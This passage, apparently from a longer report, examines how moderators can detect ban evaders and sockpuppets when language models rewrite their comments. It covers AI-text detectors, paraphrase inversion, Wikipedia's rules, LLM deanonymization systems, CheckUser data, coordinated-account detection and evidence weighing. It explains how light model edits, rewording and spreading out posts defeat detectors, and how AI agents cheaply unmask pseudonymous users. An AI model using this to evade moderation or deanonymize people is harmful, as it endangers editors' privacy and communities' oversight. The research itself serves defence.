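The results of Alperin and colleagues' impersonation tests on fan fiction, mentioned earlier, look much more alarming. Their abstract gives a maximum success rate of 78%, which comes from one of their five target authors when the model had a single story to imitate. The rate for that author fell to 59% with three stories and 42% with all six. For another author, it rose from 11% with one story to 46% with three. Still, even the averages of 50% and 55% are far above what the other two studies found.

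The verifier and the texts are the more likely causes. Stronger models can't be the reason, because Alperin and colleagues used freely downloadable models much smaller than GPT-4o or Gemini 3 Pro.

Alperin and colleagues used only one verifier, BigBird, and Zeng and Nini's results show that a single verifier can mislead. If Zeng and Nini had used only AdHominem, they would have concluded that verification can't tell an imitation from genuine writing, and if they had used only STAR, that it almost always can. Alperin and colleagues also set BigBird's threshold where it made both kinds of error at the same rate, and then counted only the pairs it had judged correctly before the rewriting. If BigBird had only just rejected a pair, a small change in the score would be enough for it to accept that pair.

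The stories were about 260 words long, so the verifier had little text to compare. Zeng and Nini's tweet test compared samples of about 2,000 and 500 words, and the reviews in Gupta and Ishihara's study were about 700 words each. Genre may also matter, because fan-fiction writers share many storytelling conventions, whereas informal messages are full of personal habits that models seem to reproduce poorly.

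No study has tested BigBird and the other verifiers on the same imitations, so we can't say how much each of these differences contributed. The disagreement gives moderators a reason not to trust a single program when it attributes a comment to a particular member, especially if the comment is short.

### Recognising machine-written text

Pelham9's owner may not care whether a model can convincingly imitate Corvedale, because comments in a generic style are enough to hide the owner's identity. The clerk can still try to determine whether a machine wrote them.

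There are two main kinds of detector. A trained detector is a neural network that has learned from thousands of texts labelled as human or machine-written. A zero-shot detector needs no labelled examples. Many zero-shot detectors measure how predictable the words are to a language model, because a model tends to produce words that other models also give a high probability.

Trained and zero-shot detectors both do well in the usual tests, in which researchers ask a model to write a whole article. Wikipedia's editors mostly use models for smaller jobs, such as summarising an article or improving a paragraph. Quaremba, Black and colleagues (2025) therefore built *WETBench* around such jobs. They collected passages from before the release of ChatGPT, had models do the same tasks as the human editors, and mixed equal numbers of human and machine versions, so that guessing would be right half the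 time. Trained detectors averaged 78% accuracy and zero-shot detectors 58%.

*TSM-Bench* (Quaremba, Black and colleagues, 2026), a later, larger version, tested 12 detectors on English, Portuguese and Vietnamese. Four ready-made detectors were each more than 93% accurate on whole articles in English, but between 47% and 73% accurate on the editing tasks.

The researchers also trained or adjusted detectors for each task. The table shows the accuracy of the best detector of each kind on English text, averaged over the six models that produced it.

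| Task | Best zero-shot detector | Best trained detector |
|---|---|---|
| Write the opening paragraph of a section | 75.6% | 89.0% |
| Continue a paragraph that a person began | 61.8% | 86.2% |
| Summarise an article | 75.8% | 91.5% |
| Make a biased paragraph neutral | 73.8% | 80.6% |
| Make a biased sentence neutral | 64.2% | 64.6% |

Detectors did worst on light changes to human writing. In *WETBench*'s English sentences, human editors removing bias deleted an average of 14% of the words and added 7%. *WETBench* instructed the models to make similarly small changes, so most of the words in the machine version were still a person's. The trained detectors were also about 16 percentage points more accurate on paragraphs than on single sentences. Talk-page replies are often only a sentence or two, and edit summaries are shorter.

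The right-hand column overstates how well the trained detectors would work in practice, because each was trained on the same task, language and model as the texts in its test. A moderator doesn't know which model a person used or for what task. Quaremba and colleagues trained four detectors, each on one English task, and tested each on the other tasks. The best, trained on summaries, averaged 72% accuracy, and two were close to guessing.

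Detectors trained on whole articles did poorly on edits partly because they had learned the wrong clues. The researchers found that one of them relied on formatting marks, such as the "==" that Wikipedia uses for headings. These marks may form a telltale pattern in an article that a model wrote in one go, but a rewritten comment usually contains none. A detector trained on the editing tasks also worked well on whole articles, and even on news and product reviews.

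Accuracy figures from balanced tests also don't show how many innocent people a detector would flag. Quaremba and colleagues cite an estimate that about 5% of new Wikipedia articles may be machine-written. Suppose a detector checks 1,000 opening paragraphs, 50 of them machine-written, and classifies 87% of each kind correctly. It would flag about 44 machine-written paragraphs and 124 human ones, so roughly three out of four flags would be wrong.

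Nobody in these tests was trying to avoid detection. Quaremba and colleagues note that other researchers have found detectors less accurate on text altered to fool them, but consider ordinary editing tasks the harder test. Moderators' detectors may therefore miss a person who has never thought about detection and only asked a model to tidy up a paragraph.

*TSM-Bench* included GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two small downloadable models, all of which now have successors. It left out translation and did not test simple grammar correction, which is probably among the most common things honest editors use a model for.

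### Turning a paraphrase back into the original

Detecting a rewrite would be more useful if software could also undo it. In 2024 Rivera Soto, the lead author of the LUAR paper, and two colleagues studied this task, which they called paraphrase inversion. They used pairs of original texts and language model paraphrases to train a model to produce the original from the paraphrase. Given a new paraphrase, the model would generate what the author might have typed.

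It is often impossible to recover the exact original from a paraphrase, because many originals lead to the same one. Harrow Lane might write "the sources are perfectly clear on this" and Corvedale "its clear from the sources", and a model might turn both into "The sources clearly support this." That sentence doesn't show which of them wrote the original. Rivera Soto and colleagues found it difficult to recover human originals word for word. Their reconstructions were still closer in style to the originals than the paraphrases were, and this improved the accuracy of authorship software.

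One version of the method also gave the inversion model information about the author's style. In a ban evasion case, the clerk would have to supply Harrow Lane's comments, which could bias the output towards Harrow Lane, as described earlier. A version without this information avoids that bias, but it can only guess at habits that the paraphrase has removed. The inversion model also learns to undo the habits of particular rewriting models, and a moderator would seldom know which one a suspect had used.

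The same team later used inversion to help detectors recognise paraphrased machine-written text. This goal is easier because the restored text only has to look machine-written, not like a particular person's writing.

### Wikipedia's rules on generated text

A reliable sign of machine writing would matter most on a site that forbids it. English Wikipedia has tightened its rules quickly. On 24 November 2025 it adopted a short guideline against using language models to generate new articles from scratch (quoted on the software developer Willison's blog, 2025). Many editors saw this as a placeholder, according to *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026).

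Its replacement came on 20 March 2026. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* reported that complaints to administrators about such text were overwhelming editors at the time. More than 40 editors took part in the discussion, and most supported the change. Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models (LLMs) now covers existing articles as well as new ones: "the use of LLMs to generate or rewrite article content is prohibited". It has two exceptions.

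Wikipedia's guideline lets editors use a model to suggest changes to their own writing, provided that they review the suggestions and the model adds no content of its own. The first version allowed "refinements", but the version quoted a week later in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) allowed "basic copyedits", which is narrower. According to the guideline, a model may go beyond what an editor asked for and change a sentence so that the cited sources no longer support it.

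The other exception is for translating articles. Engadget's *Wikipedia has banned AI-generated articles* adds that editors who do this must meet a standard of fluency. In June 2026, Wikipedia's page on large language models still described the result as a "near-blanket ban".

These exceptions apply to articles, but comparisons of writing style mostly use talk-page comments, where the rule is stricter. Wiki Education, which trains new editors, says in its post *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* that English Wikipedia prohibits generative AI in talk-page discussions. If Pelham9's comments were obviously written by a model, an administrator may therefore be able to act on them without deciding who Pelham9 is.

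Proving that a model wrote a short passage is hard, because detectors are unreliable at that length. Wiki Education mostly relied on citations rather than style when it checked new editors' work. Its staff confirmed that the cited sources existed, because models sometimes invent them. A reader can confirm in a few minutes that a source is made up, and honest editors have little reason to fear the check. The check works on articles but is less useful on talk pages, where arguments typically contain few citations.

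### A tool is not a person

Nearly perfect detection that could even name the model is less far-fetched than the results on Wikipedia's editing tasks suggest, at least for longer texts that a model writes from scratch. Gupta and Ishihara trained a program to sort their reviews into seven groups, one for human customers and one for each of the six models. It classified about 87% of all the reviews correctly, and more than 95% of the human ones. Counting words worked as well as using LUAR. Grok, for example, often used the word "Compared", and human customers often used "great". The program often confused GPT 5.2 with GPT 5.2 Pro, and sometimes classified Gemini's reviews as human, which is unsurprising since people had written so many of the sentences in them.

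If a program names a particular model as the source of a text, that is not proof either. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting* that deliberate rewriting can often lead such programs to name the wrong model.

The larger difficulty is that correctly detecting a model's writing identifies the tool but not the person using it. Pelham9's comments may carry the marks of a particular model, but so will those of everyone else who uses it, including editors who are unsure of their English, translate articles with permission, or just like tidy prose. If Harrow Lane wrote without a model, the marks are a difference between the two accounts. This might be because one person disguised their style or because two people wrote the comments.

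Likelihood ratios show how little such marks add. Assume, generously, that every returning evader uses a model, and that a tenth of the site's other members do. With a perfect detector, a machine-written comment would be ten times as probable from an evader as from anybody else. Now give the detector an accuracy of 87% on both kinds of text. It flags 87% of evaders. Among other members, it flags

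0.1 × 0.87 + 0.9 × 0.13 = 0.204

or about 20%, most of whom wrote their comments by hand. The ratio falls to 0.87 / 0.204, or about 4.3.

The ratio shrinks further as more members use models. If half of the other members use one, the detector flags half of them and the ratio is about 1.7. Once everybody does, the ratio is 1, and a machine-written comment is no evidence of whether its author is evading a ban. A clerk who recognises a model's prose in Pelham9's comments has a reason to look more closely at the account, but needs other evidence to tie it to Harrow Lane.

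## Which signals remain when writing style is gone?

Suppose the owner of Harrow Lane and Pelham9 now has a language model rewrite every comment, so the clerk learns very little from comparing the two accounts' wording. Anyone can still see what points and facts the comments contain, which articles they concern and when they were posted. Only CheckUsers can see the device and connection used to post them. The owner can change some of these signals much more easily than others.

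### What a person writes about

A rewritten comment has to keep its meaning to be useful to its author. If the old account Harrow Lane mentioned working for the water company and giving evidence to a public inquiry, and a newer account, Pelham9, mentions both in text polished by a language model, a reader who remembers Harrow Lane can still connect the two. Finding such matches among thousands of accounts used to take so much reading that hardly anybody tried.

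Language models have made the search cheap. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, built a system that links accounts mainly by what their owners disclose. It has four stages:

1. **Extract.** A language model summarises everything a person has posted as a list of identifying details, such as jobs, places and interests.
2. **Search.** The system computes an embedding of each summary and finds the candidates with the most similar ones. Unlike style embeddings, these mostly represent meaning.
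3. **Reason.** A model compares the details of the best candidates and picks one or none. In two of the three experiments, a more capable model then checked the choice.
4. **Calibrate.** The system gives each match a confidence score, and the researchers decide how high it must be to count. A higher bar means fewer wrong matches, but also fewer people found.

In the main experiment, the researchers took 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners had linked to them from the forum Hacker News, removed the links, names and other direct identifiers, and had the system search for each person among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. For comparison, they adapted an older method that researchers had used to identify people in anonymous Netflix ratings. Their version compares people on 332 attributes, such as employers and programming languages, and gives rare matches more weight.

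The table shows each method's recall when its precision had to be 90% or 99%.

| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Older checklist method | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Extract and search only | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| All four stages | 54.2% | 45.1% |

Most of the gain at 99% precision came from the reasoning stage. The search often ranked the right person near the top but not first, and a model that reasoned over the details could then pick them out. At 90% precision, recall fell only from 68% with 1,000 candidates to 55% with 89,000.

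The system did far worse when people had disclosed little. In a second experiment, Lermen and colleagues took 9,781 Reddit users who had posted both in the main film subreddit and in at least one of five smaller ones, and treated the two sets of posts as separate accounts. They reduced each set to film titles, estimated ratings and dates. At 99% precision, the system matched only 2.8% of the users, nearly half of whom had mentioned just one film in both places. At 90% precision, it matched 3.1% of the users with one film in common and 48.1% of those with ten or more. An evader who argues about a reservoir and never mentions anything personal resembles the film fans more than the Hacker News users.

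The third experiment is the closest to ban evasion, and the researchers compare it to linking an abandoned account to a new one. They split 5,000 Reddit users' histories into an earlier and a later half, separated by a year, and searched for each person's later half among 10,000 candidates. At 99% precision, the system found about a third of the users. But each half could contain hundreds of comments, whereas the median evader in Niverthi and colleagues' Wikipedia data made six edits.

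None of these people were hiding. The Hacker News users had published their identities, and the Reddit users had no reason to write differently in the second half of their histories. The researchers accept that their recall figures may therefore be too high. On Reddit, the system also relied partly on writing style, and nobody has tested it on rewritten text. It is reasonable to infer that it would still work, because it relies mainly on what people say. Malik and Awan's news result supports this inference, since LUAR still recognised journalists by their subjects after heavy rewriting.

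Lermen and colleagues also considered what happens when most users have no match, as on a real site, where few newcomers are returning evaders. They report that if only one user in 10,000 had a match, a version of the system could still find 9% of those who did, at 90% precision. Their test was too small to establish that. To reach that precision, the system could wrongly match no more than about one in a million of the users without a match. The test had only 5,000 such users, and a single wrong match among them would have lowered the precision to about 4%.

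Disclosed facts can also implicate the wrong person, because disputes attract people with a stake in them. Corvedale may be a different person who worked for the same water company as Harrow Lane and testified at the same inquiry. An evader can also stop mentioning such facts or make up others, though this takes constant care. However, the banned account's disclosures usually stay on the site.

The method also works on people who have broken no rules. In a separate test, the researchers gave AI agents (programs that use a language model to carry out multi-step tasks) anonymised descriptions of 338 Hacker News users and let them search the web. The agents correctly named 67% of the users, for one to four dollars per person. Someone who uses a throwaway account to write about a divorce or an illness usually has to give details, and a model can now compare those details with other public information.

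### Where and when an account is active

A model can rewrite a comment without changing which article it is about. Editing the same pages was among the strongest clues in Niverthi and colleagues' data on banned Wikipedia editors, and anyone can look up those edits on Wikipedia. Reddit members can now hide their histories, so moderators may see only what an account has done in their own subreddit.

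A banned user can easily avoid the pages they used to edit, but doing so may defeat the purpose of returning. The owner of Pelham9 wants a certain paragraph in a certain article and can't add it without editing that article. Someone banned for insulting strangers isn't tied to particular pages and can insult different people elsewhere. Checking for shared pages therefore works better for catching people who resume an old dispute than people who move on, though some of those who move on may behave well and not need to be caught.

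Editing the same page can be a misleading signal when interest in a topic suddenly rises. If the reservoir's dam starts to leak and makes the news, twenty people might register in a week to edit the article, and all of them will share a page with Harrow Lane. The content of their edits is better evidence than the shared page. Restoring a paragraph that only Harrow Lane ever defended is stronger evidence of a link than correcting the dam's height.

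An account's hours of activity are also public on Wikipedia, and using a model to write the comments doesn't hide them. Some evidence comes from Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Human owners set up the agents and can direct them. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) covers 27,269 agents over nine days and found that activity peaked during business hours in North America and Europe. Programs don't need sleep, so the researchers attribute the pattern to the owners' time zones.

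That pattern describes a whole site, and posting hours can seldom identify an individual. If 40% of a community's members are active at the same times of day as Harrow Lane, matching hours are at most 1 / 0.4 = 2.5 times as probable if the two accounts share an owner as if the second belongs to some other member. Adding the hour and weekday of each comment improved Solorio and colleagues' results on Wikipedia only slightly. A person's hours can also shift when they change jobs or the clocks change. A clear mismatch can be more useful, but it doesn't prove that two accounts have different owners, because people can choose when to post.

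The regularity of an account's posting times is a separate signal. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) measures it with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by the average gap. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours average 4 hours with a standard deviation of 0.7, so the coefficient is 0.18. Gaps of 1, 1, 2 and 12 hours have the same average but a standard deviation of 4.6, so the coefficient is 1.16. Moltbook's agents typically wake on a fixed schedule, so Li treats a coefficient below 0.5 as a sign that an agent was running by itself and one above 1 as a sign that a person was prompting it. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% were below 0.5 and 54.8% were above 1.

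Li's main check on this method is doubtful. Moltbook shut down for 44 hours, after which owners had to log their agents in again. Li reports that 87.7% of the accounts posting in the first six hours had irregular timing, and concludes that agents run by people returned first. Elsewhere, Li says the share of regular agents was high in the days after the restart because they resumed before people did. These explanations can't both be right. Even if the measure worked, it would only distinguish accounts that post on a schedule from those that don't, so a ban evader who types every comment would look like any other person.

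### Network and device data

CheckUser's records do not depend on wording, so they can link accounts that have hardly written anything, such as Otterbourne, the unused account that the CheckUser found in the invented case. According to Wikimedia Phabricator, the software stores the IP address, the browser's description of itself and any address that a proxy (a computer that relays someone's connection) passes on.

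By default, MediaWiki, the software that runs Wikipedia, also requests client hints, which are further details about the browser and device.

The software deletes the records after three months by default. That is long enough to cover most known evaders, since the median child account in Niverthi and colleagues' data appeared less than five days after the parent's ban. If someone waits a year, no technical record of the old account remains to compare with the new one.

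An IP address is among the easier signals to change, and it often changes unintentionally. Many internet providers reassign addresses, and a phone gets a different one when it moves from home Wi-Fi to a mobile network. A person can also use a proxy to change it deliberately. Wikipedia blocks proxies that anyone can use when it finds them, which makes this less convenient but doesn't prevent it.

A match is stronger evidence when fewer people share the address. Suppose a site has 100,000 active editors. If 3,000 of them reach it through the same mobile network's address, an innocent editor has a 3% chance of sharing that address with Harrow Lane, so a match is at most about 33 times as probable if the accounts have the same owner. If only two editors have ever used an address, a match could be up to 50,000 times as probable. But those two may be a married couple, or colleagues in one office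 who both care about the reservoir, and an average over the whole site ignores such connections. A matching browser description can also be weak evidence, because millions of people own the same phone.

Since the data is private, other editors can't check a CheckUser's reading of it. In 2015 a CheckUser linked an account to the chairman of Britain's Conservative Party, whose colleagues denied the link. Wikipedia's arbitrators found the evidence tenuous and removed the CheckUser's access to the tool. On Croatian Wikipedia, a group of administrators who had captured the site made one of their allies a CheckUser, who eventually fabricated results clearing another member. Wikimedia logs every use of the tool, and a separate commission handles complaints, but these safeguards depend on a few people.

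#### Temporary accounts

Wikipedia moved more of this evidence out of public view when it introduced temporary accounts for people who haven't logged in. *Temporary accounts go live and WMF board member self-suspends* (Bri, Soni and Oltrepier, 2025) describes these accounts, which have names such as "~2025-01234-78". A cookie, a small file that the site stores in the browser, connects a person's edits to that name, so the same person gets a different name on another device.

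The old system kept each IP address public permanently, so an editor could compare a new edit with one from ten years earlier. Under the new system, the software deletes these addresses after 90 days, as it does for registered users, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Determine if there is a need for IPs of temp users*. The entry leaves open whether volunteers need them for longer to investigate older cases.

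Editors who are not administrators can see the addresses during those 90 days only if their account is at least six months old, they have made at least 300 edits and they have shown that they need access, according to Wikipedia's *Temporary account IP viewer*. In December 2025, the site revised its privacy policy to say more precisely what editors may do with the addresses. *Wikipedia clarifies rules for accessing and disclosing temporary account IP addresses* (Sifaoui, 2025) reports that they may use them to investigate and stop abuse, such as vandalism, harassment and spam. Editors may also use a feature that displays the addresses automatically during an investigation.

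Early figures show no collapse in enforcement after temporary accounts were deployed. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Follow-up investigation of temporary accounts deployment on large wikis* compared the 30 days before and after the change on four large sites, including English Wikipedia, and also compared them with the same dates in earlier years. The numbers of new registrations, edits and total blocks did not change significantly. The share of blocks on IP addresses fell, as one would expect once most volunteers could no longer see those addresses.

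These figures cover only blocks, so they leave out evaders whom volunteers missed. The second period also ended in mid-December 2025, before the software had deleted any addresses under the 90-day rule, so it cannot show the effect of losing old addresses.

Keeping the records longer would help investigators, but it would also put editors at greater risk if somebody stole the data or a government demanded it. According to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Prepares for Increase in Threats to US Editors*, Wikimedia's lawyers have said the organisation has worked to limit how much data it holds on any user.

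### Accounts that act together

When one person runs several accounts at once, the accounts' activity may reveal the connection. They may post the same text, post in rapid bursts or comment within seconds of each other. These signals can't link Pelham9 to Harrow Lane, which has been silent since its block, but they might link Pelham9 to Otterbourne if Otterbourne started to support it.

Researchers often study signals other than writing style on Moltbook, because software writes most of the text there and some people run huge numbers of accounts. Li cites an investigation by the security company Wiz, which found that roughly 17,000 human accounts controlled the site's claimed 1.5 million agents.

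Lu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Collapse of Higher-Order Interactions Bottlenecks Collective Intelligence in AI Agent Societies*, looked for what they call puppets among 174,458 active agents. They flagged an agent if it met any one of four tests:

| Signal | What triggered it | Agents flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | More than 847 posts in three months | 410 |
| Bursts | At least three posts in a row, less than a second apart | 98,504 |
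| Duplicated text | Two posts by the same agent or cluster of agents sharing most of their three-character sequences | 80,960 |
| Synchrony | More than ten agents posting in one thread within five seconds | 27 |

Together the tests flagged 66.1% of the agents. The researchers checked 200 of the flagged agents by hand and judged 94% of the flags correct. They call 66.1% a lower bound because the test for duplicated text misses paraphrases.

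The share of agents that have an owner in common could be lower than the share flagged by at least one signal. Volume and bursts are features of a single account, and an agent that repeats its own posts can be flagged for duplicated text. On a site for software, posting three times in a second shows only that software is posting. Only the synchrony test always required several accounts to act together, and it flagged 27 agents. Requiring two signals instead of one would have flagged 37.0% of agents, and requiring three would have flagged only 32 agents.

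Zhang and colleagues flagged 13.7% of their agents using a different set of signals: identical posts under different names, pairs of agents active in the same ten-minute periods, names that differ only by a number, and agents that reply to themselves. In the largest operation they found, 136 agent names posted the same command 2,411 times to create units of a cryptocurrency. One name appeared in 141 numbered versions. The gap between 13.7% and 66.1% comes largely from different definitions and observation periods, so neither figure is a reliable estimate of how many agents shared an owner with another agent.

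One Moltbook case suggests that timing can connect accounts even when their text does not. Li found that four accounts wrote 32.4% of the comments in the data. At least two of them commented on each of 877 posts, with a median gap of 12 seconds between their comments. Almost all of their activity was on 5 February. Li concludes that one operator controlled all four.

The content of the four accounts' comments did not support this. Each account's comments were more varied than an average agent's, and for two of the accounts, comments were about as similar across the pair as within each account. Li suggests that a bot farm was using a range of instructions to produce varied text. The short gaps are weaker evidence on Moltbook than they would be elsewhere, since Zhang and colleagues found that 90.3% of posts there received their first reply within a minute. But the burst on a single day makes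 coincidence much less likely. The 12-second pattern disappeared after the burst, so a clerk who started looking a week later would have found no new examples to measure.

#### Whether these methods catch only careless operators

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their signals may miss more sophisticated coordination, and Lu and colleagues did not estimate how many puppets they missed, because nobody has a list of the real ones. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) avoided this problem by creating the campaigns themselves. They collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public channels on the messaging service Telegram, about a fifth of which concerned the conflicts in Gaza and Iran. They then added invented channels to a copy of the data, without posting anything to Telegram. Most tests used ten invented channels. Each channel published ten ordinary posts a day, written by a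 language model, and up to four that promoted an invented story.

They then tried five detectors. Each counts the pairs of matching posts between two channels and divides by the square root of the product of their post counts. Two channels with 100 posts each and 20 matches score 20 / 100 = 0.2, while two news channels with 2,000 posts each and 60 matches score 60 / 2,000 = 0.03. Without this division, large channels that covered the same events outranked the campaigns.

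The table gives each detector's AUC for the campaigns that suited it and for those that did not.

| What the detector compares | Campaign it suits | AUC | Harder campaign | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | All channels post the same text | 1 | Each channel words it differently | 0.36–0.53 |
| Shared links | Posts contain the same link | 1 | No links | About chance |
| Time of posting | Channels post within five minutes of each other | 0.95–0.97 | Posts spread over six hours | 0.42–0.54 |
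| Similar wording | Reworded posts about a distinctive name | 0.86–0.93 | No distinctive names | 0.74–0.80 |
| Similar meaning | Four campaign posts per channel a day | 1 | One a day, no distinctive names | 0.87–0.94 |

The first three detectors catch only careless operators. The researchers point out that a model can reword every post for free, and that spreading posts out or leaving out links takes no extra effort. Comparing meaning is harder to defeat, because a campaign has to keep repeating its point. This method found every campaign with four posts a day, even when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English.

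The detector had a good AUC for quiet campaigns but was of little practical use against them. With one campaign post a day, the ten most suspicious channels included at most one real campaign channel on average. To catch eight of a quiet campaign's ten channels, the detector also had to flag 16.6% of the ordinary channels, or about 30 of them.

It flagged 30% of the innocent channels that the researchers labelled alternative geopolitics and 27% of those aligned with Iran, but 2% of the Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the eight Israeli ones. Channels that relay the same news agencies or repeat the same official line resemble a campaign. In another test, the detector that compares wording flagged 62.5% of the Israeli channels, so the group most often wrongly flagged depends on the method and the moment. A subreddit whose members share a cause would face the same risk.

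Antonakaki and Ioannidis also tested their campaigns in a simulation where a language model wrote most of the ordinary channels' posts too. Even the detector that compares meaning did little better than chance there (an AUC of about 0.6), mainly because the ordinary channels were about 40 times as similar to one another as the real ones. The simulation probably exaggerates the effect, because a single model wrote all the generated posts and the campaign channels published more ordinary posts than before. The result is still consistent with the experiments on writing style, in which people who use the same model become harder to tell apart.

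*Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse* (Guo, Hu and Zhang, 2026) describes a method that looks for accounts that repeatedly take part when results are distorted, without comparing their posts. The method first looks for a distorted result, such as a product whose star ratings in some period differ from their usual pattern by more than chance would explain. It gives each period a score, positive if the ratings look more distorted than expected and negative if less. It then adds up the scores of the periods in which each account was active. An account that reviewed products in periods scoring 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2 totals 0.9, while an equally busy account whose periods scored 0.1, −0.2 and 0 totals −0.1.

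They tested this by adding invented campaigns to real Amazon reviews. When they assigned the same fake ratings to accounts that took part more and more often, the AUC rose from 0.50 to about 0.80. An operator who wants to shift a rating has to distort it somewhere, however carefully the reviews are worded. But the method can't find one person arguing about a paragraph, and the researchers say it does not cover campaigns whose accounts are free and disposable.

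### Making new accounts harder to get

Guo and colleagues reason that operators will reuse accounts that are hard to create and maintain, and that reused accounts build up a record. Waiting periods and required histories, such as the age and karma rules on some subreddits, make usable accounts harder to get. English Wikipedia's administrators can close a page to edits from accounts that are less than four days old or have fewer than ten edits. For the most disputed subjects, the thresholds are 30 days and 500 edits.

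The lower thresholds would have stopped the typical known evader from editing such a page, since the median child account in Niverthi and colleagues' data made six edits in three and a half days. But those accounts were short-lived partly because volunteers caught them, and a person who knows the rule can wait until an account qualifies or prepare one long before needing it. Antonakaki and Ioannidis note that real influence operations often use old accounts. These rules therefore mostly deter people who act on impulse, such as someone who opens a new account an hour after a ban.

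Such rules keep out honest newcomers and also reduce privacy. A rule that rewards long histories encourages people to keep one account for years, and each new detail they post makes them easier to identify, as Lermen and colleagues' results on film fans illustrate.

A much stronger barrier is to require proof of personhood, meaning proof that a user is a real person who has not already enrolled. Such schemes differ, but one that tries to protect privacy can work in four steps:

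1. An issuer checks that the applicant is a person and is new to the scheme, for example from a government document or a scan of the iris.
2. The issuer certifies a credential on the person's phone, which contains a secret number.
3. When the person joins a site, the phone combines the secret with the site's name in a calculation that nobody can practically reverse. It sends the site the result, along with a mathematical proof that the secret belongs to a valid credential.
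4. The same person always produces the same result on that site, but a different one on every other site, so two sites can't match their users by comparing results.

World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, enrols people by scanning their irises. A site using such a scheme could ban the scan result instead of the username. If the owner of Harrow Lane came back as Pelham9, the site would recognise the same result at registration, whatever the new account's writing style or IP address.

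The site would recognise permitted second accounts in the same way. A Wikipedia editor who uses a pseudonym to write about an authoritarian government would have to trust the site never to reveal, even to a court or a thief, which main account has the same result as the pseudonymous one. The designers could limit the damage by adding the subreddit's name to the calculation in step 3, so that a person's accounts in different subreddits would produce unrelated results. A ban from one subreddit would still hold there. The designers could also let each person have two or three results per site, which would allow a throwaway account but also give every evader one or two extra chances.

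The scheme has other drawbacks that the mathematics doesn't address. Some people have no documents, or don't want to let a company scan their eyes. Holders can lend or sell their credentials, so the scheme establishes that some enrolled person opened an account, but not who is typing or whether a model wrote the words. Wrongful bans would also be harder to escape. Today, someone moderators wrongly banned can quietly start again, against the rules, but with one result per person, the ban would follow them until somebody reversed it.

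Jacob Rogers, a Wikimedia lawyer quoted by 404 Media, said that several language editions of Wikipedia let people open a separate account for controversial articles and register it with the administrators. This protects editors from the public but not from the administrators, who know both names. It doesn't stop ban evaders, because they would not register their new accounts.

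## How should moderators weigh the evidence that is left?

A clerk who suspects that Pelham9 belongs to the owner of Harrow Lane may have several clues: somewhat similar wording, an article that both accounts edited, and a mobile network that both used. Each clue also fits many innocent people. To judge the clues together, the clerk has to know how rare returning evaders are, and whether innocent people who show one clue tend to show the others as well.

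### Starting from the base rate

Suppose, with invented figures, that 1 new account in 1,000 belongs to a ban evader. A detector compares each new account's writing with that of banned accounts, and it flags 70% of evaders' accounts and 5% of all others. Out of 100,000 new accounts, it would correctly flag 70 of the 100 that belong to evaders and wrongly flag 4,995 of the other 99,900. Only 70 of the 5,065 flagged accounts, or about 1.4%, would belong to evaders.

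Catching more evaders would barely raise the share of flagged people who are evaders. If the detector found all 100, the share would rise only to 2%. If it still found 70 but wrongly flagged 0.5% of other people instead of 5%, the share would rise to about 12%.

A flag at this stage is therefore only a reason to look at an account. According to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Display suggested investigations to CheckUsers* (2025), developers first described a planned feature as displaying "suspicious accounts", then changed the words to "suggested investigations". The second wording is fairer to the people whose accounts are listed.

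Nobody knows the real base rate of sockpuppets. Raszewski and De Kock wanted realistic proportions in their Wikipedia data, but decided that the true ratio of genuine users to sockpuppets would be too extreme for a model to learn from. They aimed instead for two innocent edits for every sockpuppet edit, a ratio they called arbitrary.

Moderators also seldom pick accounts at random. Somebody reported Pelham9 for a reason, and reported accounts are far more likely to be guilty than other accounts. In the larger collection that Solorio and colleagues built, administrators had confirmed about three suspects in four, which gives odds of 3 to 1. Those odds already include whatever made the reporter suspicious. According to Wikimedia's help page for CheckUsers, almost all requests arise because two editors were behaving the same way. If a clerk starts from 3 to 1 and then adds weight for the shared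 article, the article counts twice. The clerk can start from the odds for all new accounts and add every clue, or start from the odds for reported accounts and add only the clues the reporter had not used.

### Multiplying the clues

Take the first route, and treat Harrow Lane's owner as the only banned person likely to come back. The starting odds are 1 to 999. The clues, still with invented figures, have these likelihood ratios:

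- **Style.** The detector flags 70% of evaders and 5% of others, so a flag has a ratio of 70 / 5 = 14.
- **Page overlap.** Half of returning evaders edit one of their old pages, and 1 newcomer in 200 happens to edit one of Harrow Lane's. The ratio is 0.5 / 0.005 = 100.
- **Network.** 60% of evaders return through the mobile network they used before, and 3% of other members use it. The ratio is 60 / 3 = 20.

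The ratios multiply to 28,000, which turns odds of 1 to 999 into about 28 to 1, or a probability of 97%. If the owner has a language model rewrite every comment, and the style comparison can no longer separate evaders from anyone else, its ratio becomes 1. The odds then fall to about 2 to 1, and a clerk who blocked on those odds would be wrong in about one case in three.

Even that is too confident, because the clues are not independent. A detector that responds partly to topic will flag innocent editors of the reservoir article far more often than innocent editors in general. If it flags 35% of the article's innocent editors, the style ratio in the product should be 70 / 35 = 2.

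The network clue has the same problem. People who live near a reservoir are more likely to edit the article about it, and many of them may use the same provider. If 15% of the article's innocent editors are on Harrow Lane's network, the ratio is 60 / 15 = 4. The table shows the effect of these corrections.

| | Clues treated as independent | The same, after rewriting | Allowing for overlap | Allowing for overlap, after rewriting |
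|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 14 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Shared page | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Shared network | 20 | 20 | 4 | 4 |
| Product | 28,000 | 2,000 | 800 | 400 |
| Odds of a shared owner | 28 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 4 to 5 | 2 to 5 |
| Probability | 97% | 67% | 44% | 29% |

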